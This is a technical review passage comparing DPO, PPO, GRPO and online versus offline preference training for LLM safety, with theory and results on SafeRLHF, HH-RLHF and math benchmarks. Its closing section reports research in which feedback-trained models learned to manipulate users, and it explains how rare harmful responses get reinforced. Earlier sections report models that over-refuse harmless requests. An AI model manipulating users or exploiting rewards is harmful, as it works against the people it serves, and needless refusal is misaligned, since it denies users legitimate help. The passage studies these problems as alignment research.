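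An all-or-nothing reward also brings back the problem of too little spread between scores. GRPO's rescaling can enlarge small gaps, but the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same score. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how this happens in safety training as the sampled responses become more alike.

Some reward designs make over-refusal worse. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used GRPO to reward models for exploring harmful ideas in their reasoning and then giving a safe answer. The answers became safe early in training, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, and the models refused harmless requests more often. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts balanced safety and refusal better than a single preference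 reward.

OpenAI has also moved away from rewarding refusal itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and otherwise favours helpfulness. Models trained this way were much more helpful than models trained to refuse, and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The supervised training also changed, so these gains can't be attributed to the reward alone.

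The reward signal can therefore affect safety much more than the Tülu results suggest. It is less clear whether it matters more than the algorithm, because Mu and Lee each used a single reinforcement learning algorithm. When trained on the Chatbot Arena votes, which rewarded the wrong behaviour, PPO and DPO models differed by 12 points on safety. The algorithm may matter most when the reward is bad, but testing that would require training models with several algorithms on both good and bad safety rewards.

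## Responses missing from the data: DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the strongest early case for PPO. They argued that DPO can shift probability to responses absent from the preference data, and that PPO's KL penalty guards against this. On the safety dataset SafeRLHF, their PPO model scored 44 points higher than their DPO model. Changing only DPO's starting model and its preference pairs closed most of that gap, and DPO did better than PPO on one version of the data.

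### Three responses and one comparison

Suppose the bleach question has only three possible answers. The reference model gives the warning and the bare refusal a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the cheerful yes. The data contain a single comparison, in which the warning beats the refusal. Write a and b for the policy's probabilities of the warning and the refusal. The two reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel:

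DPO loss = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy that always gives the warning reaches this minimum. So does a policy that gives the warning 10% of the time and the cheerful yes 90% of the time, even though no comparison in the data favors the cheerful yes. PPO cannot learn the second policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives an answer the reference model never gives.

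Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model trained on the data also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimize this loss.

### What survives when no probability is zero

The example needs a reference probability of exactly zero, which real language models don't assign. Their last layer gives every token a positive probability, so every text has a positive probability too, however small. Suppose the reference model gives the cheerful yes a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly between the other two answers.

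PPO then loses its absolute protection because the KL penalty is now finite, and its best policy depends on how the reward model scores an answer absent from its training data. With β at 0.1, the policy gives the cheerful yes 0.2% of the time if the reward model scores it level with the warning, 23% if it scores 0.5 higher, and 98% if it scores 1 higher. A lead of 0.84 produces the same 10/90 split as before, and a reward model with that lead fits the one comparison as well as any other. So PPO can reach the bad policy too, and the theorem rules this out only when the reference policy gives the cheerful yes zero probability.

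Song and colleagues also object that the example lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount, and that it assumes labellers always prefer the warning, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap in reward.

The DPO half of the argument still holds. The loss doesn't depend on the cheerful yes, and as *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, a policy can minimize it and still do anything outside the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the best policy is unique if the reference model gives every response a positive probability and every response can appear in the comparisons. Language models meet the first condition automatically, but no real dataset comes close to meeting the second.

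Training won't necessarily find a bad policy just because that policy minimizes the loss. If each of the three answers had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the warning's score, lower the refusal's by the same amount and leave the cheerful yes alone, so its probability would stay at or below the original 0.1%. But in a neural network all the answers share the same weights, so training on one pair also changes the scores of answers outside it. The likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues measured is an example in which unseen answers gained probability.

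A change to the loss can remove most of this freedom without new labels. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show that the DPO loss is the sum of two terms. One uses the labels, and the other only holds the policy near the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes both on the labelled pairs, although the second needs no labels and could cover every response. If the second term did cover every response, and a best policy existed, training would multiply the probability of every unseen response by the same factor. The factor would be larger for responses that usually win and smaller for those that usually lose. In the bleach example, the factor for the cheerful yes cannot exceed 2, because the warning starts at almost 50% and must have a larger factor. The cheerful yes would therefore stay below 0.2%.

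Nobody can compute that term over every possible text, so Guo and colleagues treat all the unseen responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. In their experiments, this method performed as well as DPO or better.

### Eight prompts and eight responses

Xu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which no probability was zero. They used eight prompts and eight responses, with a different correct response for each prompt, and trained small neural networks on data that covered only some of the possible comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but PPO still learned the correct policy.

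This is better evidence than the three-response example, because the effect appears with ordinary probabilities. It is weaker evidence that PPO succeeded because of the KL penalty. Raising a response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 adds only 0.74 to its log-ratio. If β was 0.1, as in their main experiments, the penalty on that response was about 0.07, and a slightly inflated reward would outweigh it. PPO may have succeeded because the reward model scored the correct responses higher still. The experiment is also tiny, and the paper does not report how often the result recurs with other random datasets.

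### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues replace the example with a general theory. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the data, and they define two kinds of coverage. Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π, prompt x and response y

A policy could put all its probability on any one response, so this requires the reference model to give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

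Both kinds of training start by learning a reward, an explicit one for PPO and an implicit one for DPO. Let e be the average squared error of that reward on the reference model's own responses. How far each method can fall short of the best policy is then at most

DPO: a constant × C_global × √e

PPO: a constant × C_local × √e

C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller, so PPO's guarantee is at least as good as DPO's. PPO's guarantee requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, which is a reasonable assumption because developers often clip or rescale rewards. If the scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of PPO's best policy from the reference model is at most 2R/β, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference model for local coverage to be sufficient. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no such bound.

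Song and colleagues prove that, without global coverage, DPO can fail completely even when its implicit reward is nearly right. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers, and the implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both. With β at 0.1, each answer gets e⁻¹, or 37%, of its ideal probability. The other 63% of the total probability goes to answers that the reference model never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the policy's value under the training objective minus infinity.

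This proof also requires a probability of zero. If the reference model instead gives the third answer one time in a million, the same policy has a KL divergence of about 8 and its penalty is 0.8. That is still eight times the error that caused it, and the penalty grows as the answer becomes less likely under the reference model. So when the probabilities are positive, a small error can still do a lot of damage to a DPO policy, but the damage is finite.

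PPO's guarantee can also be too loose to help. Xu and colleagues clipped rewards at 20 and set β to 0.1, which allows a KL divergence from the reference model of up to 400. In Song and colleagues' summarization experiments, the DPO models reached a KL divergence of only 45 to 69, with no constraint beyond the DPO loss. The theory gives a reason to expect PPO to stray less than DPO, but at these settings it does not ensure that PPO stays close to the reference model.

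Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels or reward model. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. Controlling drift on the policy's own responses therefore helps even when the preference data stay the same.

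Offline and online methods differ less sharply than the theory first suggests. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for both PPO and DPO. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, so it is only about 7 for a response that becomes 1,000 times as likely. The chi-squared penalty they prefer grows with the ratio itself, so it is on the order of 1,000 for the same response. Changing one line of the DPO loss has the same effect as adding this penalty. Their method is entirely offline, but it can match a good policy even if the data cover only that policy. PPO has no such guarantee, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it cannot have one. Raheja and Pochhi state the opposite in their survey, that covering the best policy is enough for online methods,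 but this is a stronger claim than the theorem they cite.

Sampling can also improve coverage as training proceeds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple class of models in which DPO trains in rounds, each time on new labelled responses from the latest policy. If the batches are large enough, every round brings the policy closer to the ideal one, so its next responses are more informative. The number of comparisons needed to get within a distance ε of the ideal policy grows with log(1/ε), whereas any method limited to responses from the original model needs a number that grows with 1/ε². Ignoring constants, these factors are about 5 and 10,000 when ε is 0.01. Every round uses the DPO loss, so the gain comes from the responses. The paper also describes a way of choosing responses before training that needs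 only two rounds, so careful collection can replace much of the sampling.

Missing responses are not always a problem. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best response is absent from the data but shares features with responses that are present. In this example, DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and correctly raises the probability of the absent one.

### The SafeRLHF pairs

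Dai, Pan and colleagues built the dataset at Peking University for *Safe RLHF* (2023). Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organized answer wins on helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks wins on harmlessness.

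Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference. Xu and colleagues used a version with more than 30,000 comparisons. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a larger collection with 166,800 comparisons, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

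Dai and colleagues kept the two labels separate during training and treated harm as a constraint. Xu and colleagues merged the labels because they wanted to compare standard DPO with standard PPO, which take one preference per pair. If both responses were safe, they marked the more helpful one as chosen. Otherwise, they marked the safer one as chosen, so when both responses were unsafe, the chosen response was still harmful, only less so than the other.

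### How much of the gap closes

Xu and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions. They then trained this model further with SFT on the safe responses in SafeRLHF to make a second starting model. The first model is labeled "general" in the table, and the second is labeled "safe".

The safety score is the share of test responses that Dai's cost model, which scores harm, classifies as harmless. Helpfulness is the average score from Dai's reward model, relative to a model that Dai's group had released. It has no fixed scale. "Mixed pairs" have one safe and one unsafe response.

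| Training | Starting model | Preference pairs | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | General | None | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | General | All | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | Safe | All | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO | Safe | All except those with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO | Safe | Mixed pairs only | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds | Safe | The model's own responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
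| PPO | General | All | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Safe | All | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| PPO | Not stated | All except those with two unsafe responses | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| PPO | Not stated | Mixed pairs only | 94.9% | −8.04 |

With the same starting model and the same pairs, PPO leads DPO by 44.1 points on safety, a much larger gap than any between them in the Tülu experiments. Changing only DPO's starting model closes 37% of the gap. Removing the pairs with two unsafe responses closes another 20%, and then removing those with two safe responses closes a further 34%. Together, the three changes close 92% of the gap while keeping DPO's loss the same. Each filter was added to the earlier changes, so these shares might differ in another order.

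Xu and colleagues attribute the effect of the starting model to distribution shift, meaning that the Alpaca model writes differently from the responses in the data. But SFT on safe responses also makes a model safer before DPO begins. The main results don't include a score for the safe starting model. Another of their tables lists a Llama 2 SFT model with a safety score of 52.1%, and if that is the same model, it began about 10 points ahead of the Alpaca model. The shift may also have been small, because Dai and colleagues collected their first responses from an older Llama model with the same Alpaca training.

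In the last DPO runs, the model wrote new responses and a reward model labelled them. The safety score reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, as one would expect if poor coverage was the problem. However, these runs differ from ordinary DPO in using a reward model as well as in the source of the responses. The next section covers experiments that compare fixed with fresh responses more directly.

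Helpfulness is harder for DPO to recover. Only two DPO runs were more than 95% safe, and both scored nearly 3 points below Dai's model on helpfulness. PPO scored above Dai's model and was 99.5% safe.

The paper's main comparison is between PPO trained on all the pairs and DPO trained on the mixed pairs, so the two algorithms did not have the same data. In that comparison, DPO looks almost as safe as PPO (95.8% against 99.5%) but much less helpful. If Xu and colleagues had chosen the DPO run without the doubly unsafe pairs, DPO would have looked more helpful than PPO (2.46 against 1.69) but much less safe.

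### The same filters under PPO

An appendix gives PPO's results on the filtered data, which allow a fairer comparison. When both algorithms start from the safe model and train on all the pairs, PPO leads DPO by 27.8 points on safety and 6.1 on helpfulness. Without the pairs in which both responses are unsafe, its lead falls to 11.8 points on safety and 3.4 on helpfulness. When only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response are used, DPO leads by 0.9 points on safety and 5.2 on helpfulness.

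The reversal comes from single runs, and the filtered PPO runs may have used the general starting model. Still, PPO's helpfulness fell from 5.88 to −8.04, a larger difference than any between the two algorithms on the same pairs. Xu and colleagues report that this PPO model often declined to answer. Training on just the mixed pairs teaches the reward model only to recognize safety. Because a refusal is always safe, PPO optimized that reward effectively but produced a nearly useless model.

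Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's safety score by 9 points and lowered PPO's by 7. This makes sense if PPO's reward model learns degrees of harm from such pairs. PPO can then search for a response safer than either of the two, whereas DPO can only favour one harmful text over another. A developer who uses DPO's safety score to decide which pairs to remove could therefore discard examples that improve PPO's.

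Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to the starting model, because moving from the general to the safe model raised DPO's safety score by 16.4 points and PPO's by 0.1. But PPO was already at 99.5% and had little room to improve. Helpfulness scores, which have no ceiling, rose by 2.6 points for DPO and 2.8 for PPO. A separate test on APPS, a set of programming problems, supports their conclusion better. With a 13-billion-parameter model, SFT before DPO raised the share of problems solved from 0.2% to 12.8%, while PPO's share rose from 13.8% to 15.1%.

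All the safety scores rely on an imperfect judge. Dai's cost models agreed with the crowdworkers' safety labels on 85% to 96% of test responses, so differences of a few points near the top of the scale mean little. PPO's reward model and the judge were also trained on labels from the same project, so PPO can exploit any error they share without the judge detecting it. People compared the two algorithms' answers only on HH-RLHF.

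Later work supports the idea that the pairs and the starting model account for much of DPO's weakness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions and about 10,800 mixed pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO and PPO both did better on safety than the other methods, as judged by a much larger model that agreed with human experts on 98% of safety comparisons. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) trained two models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on the harmful requests in AdvBench. Mistral 7B gave safe responses to 45.2% and Llama 3 8B to 78.3%. Cutting the two responses in each pair to the same length, so that training concentrated on their openings, raised these scores to 82.1% and 87.3%. Mistral's gain of 36.9 points, made without changing the DPO loss, is nearly as large as PPO's original lead over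 DPO.

Xu and colleagues also tested coverage on HH-RLHF, using a separate reward model as the judge. The model scored 0.532 after SFT. With only one part of the helpfulness data, DPO reached 0.544 and PPO 0.602. With the full dataset, DPO reached 0.615 and PPO 0.718. PPO on the partial data did slightly worse than DPO on the full data. The data and the algorithm had effects of about the same size here, and PPO gained more from the extra data than DPO did.

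### The details that made PPO work

Xu and colleagues found three changes that improved PPO. The first was advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A response's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds what the value model predicted. The second was a larger batch, 512 responses by default compared with 64 in the baseline. The third was a moving reference model. Its weights follow a running average of the policy's weights instead of staying frozen, so the KL penalty pulls the policy less and less towards the original SFT model.

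The table adds these changes one at a time. The HH-RLHF column gives the average score from the separate reward model. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContest column gives the share of harder competition problems solved within 1,000.

| Training | HH-RLHF | APPS | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
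| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

On code, PPO helps only with these three changes. Without them, the baseline more than halved the model's score on APPS, and a team that ran it might reasonably conclude that PPO does not work. The changes hardly matter on dialogue, where the baseline scored 0.706, already far above DPO's 0.611 on the same data. Leaving them out could therefore explain why some groups fail to reproduce PPO's lead on code, but it is a poor explanation for the near-ties on dialogue data, such as PPO's 0.1-point lead on HH-RLHF in the Tülu experiments. Xu and colleagues did not repeat this test on SafeRLHF, so nobody knows how much the changes contributed to PPO's safety score.

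The choice of judge may explain more of PPO's lead over DPO on dialogue. The lead looks large on the reward model's scale, but when GPT-4 compared their answers to 100 HH-RLHF prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

Tuning was also uneven. For DPO, Xu and colleagues searched over batch sizes and tried three values of β on HH-RLHF, which made little difference, but they kept one learning rate throughout. They made three improvements to PPO itself and kept the PPO checkpoint that scored highest on validation data. More tuning might have helped DPO, but it probably would not have closed the gap on CodeContest. A PPO model with 34 billion parameters solved 22.4% of the test problems there when it could submit ten programs for each, compared with 15.2% after SFT. DPO, trained on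 correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and produced a lot of meaningless code. The labels had been checked with test cases, so noisy preferences cannot be the reason.

The moving reference model is also hard to reconcile with the theory. According to Xu and colleagues, PPO avoids unseen responses because the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model, and the coverage results likewise assume a fixed reference. Yet PPO did best on code when the reference followed the policy, which weakens that constraint. Fresh responses and a reward model that generalizes well may therefore explain more of PPO's success than the penalty does. Running PPO on SafeRLHF with a frozen reference, with a moving one, and with no penalty would help settle this. Xu and colleagues did run PPO without the penalty (β = 0) on HH-RLHF, where it scored 0.705, almost as high as the 0.718 with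 the penalty.

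## Fixed responses against fresh ones

When Xu and colleagues ran DPO on fresh responses, they also added a reward model, so those runs can't isolate the effect of the responses. Other groups have tested the source of the responses separately by comparing the same loss on stored responses and on responses the policy generates during training. Among the choices developers usually count as part of the algorithm, the source of the responses has the best evidence of a large effect.

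### One loss on stored and new responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the IPO loss on both fixed and fresh responses. They used 770-million-parameter models from Google's older T5 family and four sets of preference pairs: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and Chatbot Arena votes. In place of human labellers, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel every pair and later to judge the trained models.

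The offline runs trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from those pairs and then labelled new responses from the current policy. Both kinds of run therefore relied on the same judgements, but the online runs received them through a model that made mistakes.

At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies still generally had higher win rates, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. More tuning doesn't explain the online advantage, since Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for offline training but only one configuration for online training. The difference in best results was smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena than for summarization and helpfulness, so fresh responses may matter less for safety than for general quality.

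### The same pairs in a different order

Online training produces more varied responses than a stored dataset contains, which could fully explain its lead over offline training. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because each update starts from the same weights and uses the same pairs. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared. The shuffled pairs brought offline training close to the online result only on Chatbot Arena.

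Order may matter because each pair in an online run compares answers that the policy is likely to give at that moment. On the bleach question, the policy might write two clumsy warnings early in the run, and later two good ones that differ in a detail. After shuffling, the first update may compare two polished warnings that the policy would almost never write, and changing their relative probability has little effect on what it does write. The match needn't be exact, though, since a little shuffling did no harm and performance fell only when the team shuffled more thoroughly.

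Better responses also helped little. Tang and colleagues had a finished online policy write both responses in every pair and the 11-billion-parameter model label the pairs. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, although the policy that wrote them was far better. Pairs that combined a response from the SFT model with one from an early online policy worked better than pairs from two later policies. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models became safest when trained on pairs of their own answers.

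Preference accuracy can also be misleading. The offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed at about 50% or below but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to the win rate.

The team also tried a loss that only imitates the better of two responses, without training against the worse one. Online training still led on two of three datasets, but training on shuffled online pairs now did about as well. So the order of the pairs seems to matter more for a loss like IPO, and their variety more for imitation.

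Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training slowly.

### When good answers are rare

Fresh responses don't help equally on every task. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) suspected that fresh responses help most when the starting model rarely gives the best answers. They tested this with rewards based on length, which made the right answer easy to measure.

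In one task, shorter responses were better, so the ideal response was one the starting model would hardly ever write. In another, the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the data and a length the starting model already produced often. The team trained with PPO and varied how many responses it collected before updating the policy. With small batches, every response came from the current policy, but with larger ones, some came from a version up to three updates old.

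Fresher responses clearly helped on the short-response task but made little difference on the average-length task. They helped even more when the team made the preference data unlike the starting model's own responses, by greatly shortening 95% of the responses in the data. Fresher responses also improved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model under two other algorithms on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic test that uses a reward model in place of people.

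Tajwar and colleagues also studied the negative gradient, an update that makes some responses less likely. DPO and PPO both use it, but imitating only the chosen responses does not. DPO did much better than imitation on the short-response task and when the team trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, but the two were about equal on the average-length task.

DPO on fresh responses, which combines both ingredients, learned faster than offline DPO and PPO on the short-response tasks and ended with better policies. All the methods did about equally well when responses of the ideal length were already common. PPO also combines both ingredients, so it may have done worse because its loss made weaker use of each batch. Tajwar and colleagues warn that DPO on fresh responses won't always beat PPO.

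Their theory describes how on-policy training moves probability. Write p(x) for the policy's current probability of response x, q(x) for its probability under the ideal policy, and η for the learning rate. If each response has its own adjustable score, one step changes its log-probability by

η · p(x) · [ log( q(x) / p(x) ) + KL(p ‖ q) ] + a constant

The factor p(x) appears because a policy can learn from a response only when it generates that response. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the ideal policy gives each half the time, the push on an answer is almost 30 times as large when the current policy gives it 10% of the time as when it gives it 0.1% of the time.

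That seems to contradict the experiments, where fresh responses helped most when the ideal ones were rare. But a model can reach rare responses in stages. If it writes 200 tokens on average, it will sometimes write 150, and once 150 is normal it will sometimes write 100. Stored responses stay the same as the model changes. When there are no intermediate steps, as when a model either endorses mixing bleach and vinegar or doesn't, on-policy training could be slow to find a rare answer, whether good or bad.

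### DPO with fresher and fresher responses

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 paper from Meta by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, directly compared DPO with GRPO, starting every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A copy of the model wrote the responses, and the DPO runs differed in how often this copy received the latest weights. In offline DPO the copy never received new weights, so all responses came from the starting model. In online DPO it received them after every training step, and in semi-online DPO after every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

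They trained on two tasks. For competition-style mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. For general requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, an existing reward model scored the responses, and each DPO pair contained the best and the worst. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests, Math500 and held-out NuminaMath problems, and results on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

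| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
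| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In this experiment, the source of the responses matters much more than the loss. Going from offline to online DPO adds 11 points on average across the four tests, and 23 on AlpacaEval 2, the largest gain. Online DPO and GRPO differ by only about two points on average, and GRPO's lead on Arena-Hard reverses when an older version of GPT-4 is the judge, with online DPO ahead 60.1 to 55.0.

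On the mathematics task, the team also tried a version of DPO that pairs every correct solution with every incorrect one, and then added the GRPO loss to it. Neither change to the loss made a substantial difference. An extra SFT term on the chosen responses didn't help either, probably because those responses weren't losing much probability without it.

Offline DPO had a fairly good dataset here. The responses came from the model about to be trained, and the program or reward model that labelled them was the same one used in the online runs. Starting with a model's own responses is therefore not enough, because they go out of date as the model learns.

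The responses go out of date slowly, however. In mathematics, refreshing them every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them every step. This simplifies training because a developer can generate many responses in parallel while the policy trains on earlier ones. Tajwar and colleagues found that much smaller delays made PPO perform worse. Delays may affect DPO less because its loss, unlike PPO's, doesn't assume that the current policy wrote the responses. The longest workable delay also depends on the task, since a 100-step delay made training on the WildChat requests unstable.

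Lanchantin and colleagues trained only one starting model, and their standard errors for mathematics measure variation between sampled solutions, not between training runs. Differences of a point or two between the online methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. The gap on the chat benchmarks is much too large to be explained by variation between runs, but some of it may come from the reward model giving long answers higher scores. Responses grew longer during online training, and the benchmarks only partly adjust for length.

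Online training also hurt performance on other tasks more. After online DPO on WildChat alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks gave 57.3% and slightly better chat scores. None of these models were tested for safety. A reward that ignores harm could weaken refusals just as this one lowered math accuracy, and more effective training would then weaken them further.

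### Better results without new judgements

The gains in Tang's experiments are puzzling in theory because processing the stored pairs cannot add information about the preferences behind them. Swamy and colleagues had also proved that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, so they looked for the assumption that fails in practice.

In their summarization runs, online DPO led offline DPO by a fairly steady 10 to 12 points of win rate as they varied the amount of preference data. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without further human labels. The offline runs took just as many training steps, so extra steps can't explain the lead.

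Experiments gave little support to several other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra responses simply make the optimization easier. Online training also improved the offline policy when the reward model had learned only from the SFT model's responses, so the improvement did not require training the reward model on a wide range of responses.

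An ordinary reward model ranked responses in unseen pairs from the same data better than a DPO policy did, even though both started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. The reward model was also better at picking the best of several new summaries.

Swamy and colleagues think that this is because judging a response is often easier than writing one. A reward model looks at a finished answer about bleach and needs to recognize whether it recommends the mixture. A policy has to choose each word before the rest exists. Ignoring the reference model and setting β to 1, the value of a possible next word is

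Q(text so far, next word) = log of the sum of e^( r(y) ), over all responses y that begin that way

Suppose only two answers begin with "Yes". One recommends the mixture and has a reward of −1. The other says that each product works well alone but the two are dangerous together, and has a reward of 2. The value of starting with "Yes" is log(e^(−1) + e²), or about 2.05, and it depends entirely on the answers that can follow. DPO has to learn such values directly from the pairs. Online training first learns the simpler rule about finished answers, then uses computation to find which words lead to good ones.

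If the reward model has learned a simple rule, online training narrows the search to policies that do well under simple rules. Offline DPO searches all the policies the network can express, including many that fit the stored preference pairs by accident. The pairs give DPO just as much information, but there are too few of them to rule out the accidental fits.

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this first by asking for two-word summaries, which are much easier to write. Online training improved the offline policy by about one point at most. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. To judge by that measure, a model would need the human summary, which it could then simply output. Online training brought no improvement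 in this test.

Both results support the explanation without ruling out others. The coverage theory of Song and colleagues also predicts a smaller gap for two-word summaries, because there are far fewer possible responses for the data to miss. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not determine the human summary for a new post, and a poor reward model would limit online training under any theory. The best further evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the policy's size, as expected if judging summaries is easier than writing them.

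If the argument is right, online training should improve safety most where harm is easy to recognize but a good answer is hard to write. Requests about self-harm may be an example, since a judge can easily spot dangerous advice but writing a useful reply takes skill. None of these studies tested this.

### Is it the data or the algorithm?

These experiments bear on whether fresh sampling should count as better data or a better algorithm. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) comes close to treating it as better data when it describes online preference optimization as applying the same kind of preference signal to responses closer to the current policy's own. The theory of Kim and colleagues likewise attributes the benefit to improving coverage.

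Tang's shuffled pairs support the view that the algorithm matters. Anyone could store and share the dataset, but it lost most of its value outside the training run that produced it.

Swamy's experiments fit this reading too, because in both studies the models that labelled fresh responses had learned only from the original pairs. Lanchantin's results are more mixed. In that study, an outside reward model or an answer-checking program labelled thousands of responses that offline DPO never saw, and those labels added new information.

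The two readings lead to different plans. A developer who thinks the problem is the data can keep ordinary DPO and collect pairs in rounds, each time asking people or a judge model to compare responses from the latest model. This needs more labels but no reinforcement learning. A developer who thinks the problem is the algorithm can keep the existing labels, train a reward model on them, and use it to label fresh responses from the model being trained. This is the better plan when human judgements are expensive, provided the reward model is accurate on those responses. Neither reading justifies paying for a large set of other models' answers just because the answers are good.

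Stored responses may still have an advantage because they need less compute. Lanchantin and colleagues set aside 8 of their 40 GPUs to generate responses, and the share would be larger for tasks with long outputs. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to do online research, avoids generating responses during training. It samples several attempts at each task from the SFT model, pairs the two best with the two worst, and runs DPO on about 21,000 such pairs. Tang's results suggest that this is a sensible way to build a stored dataset, and Lanchantin's results suggest that a second round of sampling would probably improve on it.

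### Rare harmful behaviour

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) argue in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that fresh responses might also protect a safe model from a bad reward, if a policy learns mostly from what it already does. They contrast their GRPO runs with the experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where KTO on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings taught Llama 3 8B to manipulate users who gave unwise feedback.

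KTO and GRPO both sample from the current model, but they select training examples differently. The KTO runs collected 160 conversations per round, one for each prompt, and trained on only the 10 with the highest rewards and the 10 with the lowest. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them. Suppose a model encourages a user to drink 1% of the time, and the simulated user always loves it. On average, 1.6 of the 160 conversations will contain this encouragement. If they all reach the top 10, they make up 16% of KTO's positive examples. GRPO doesn't select this way, so such responses remain 1% of its training data.

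GRPO, however, also strongly reinforces a rare harmful answer whenever it appears and gets a much higher reward than the rest of its group. In a group of five responses where one gets a high reward and the others get the same low one, GRPO's rescaling gives the high one a value of +2 and the others −0.5. Both methods can therefore spread such behaviour, though selecting the extremes should spread it faster.

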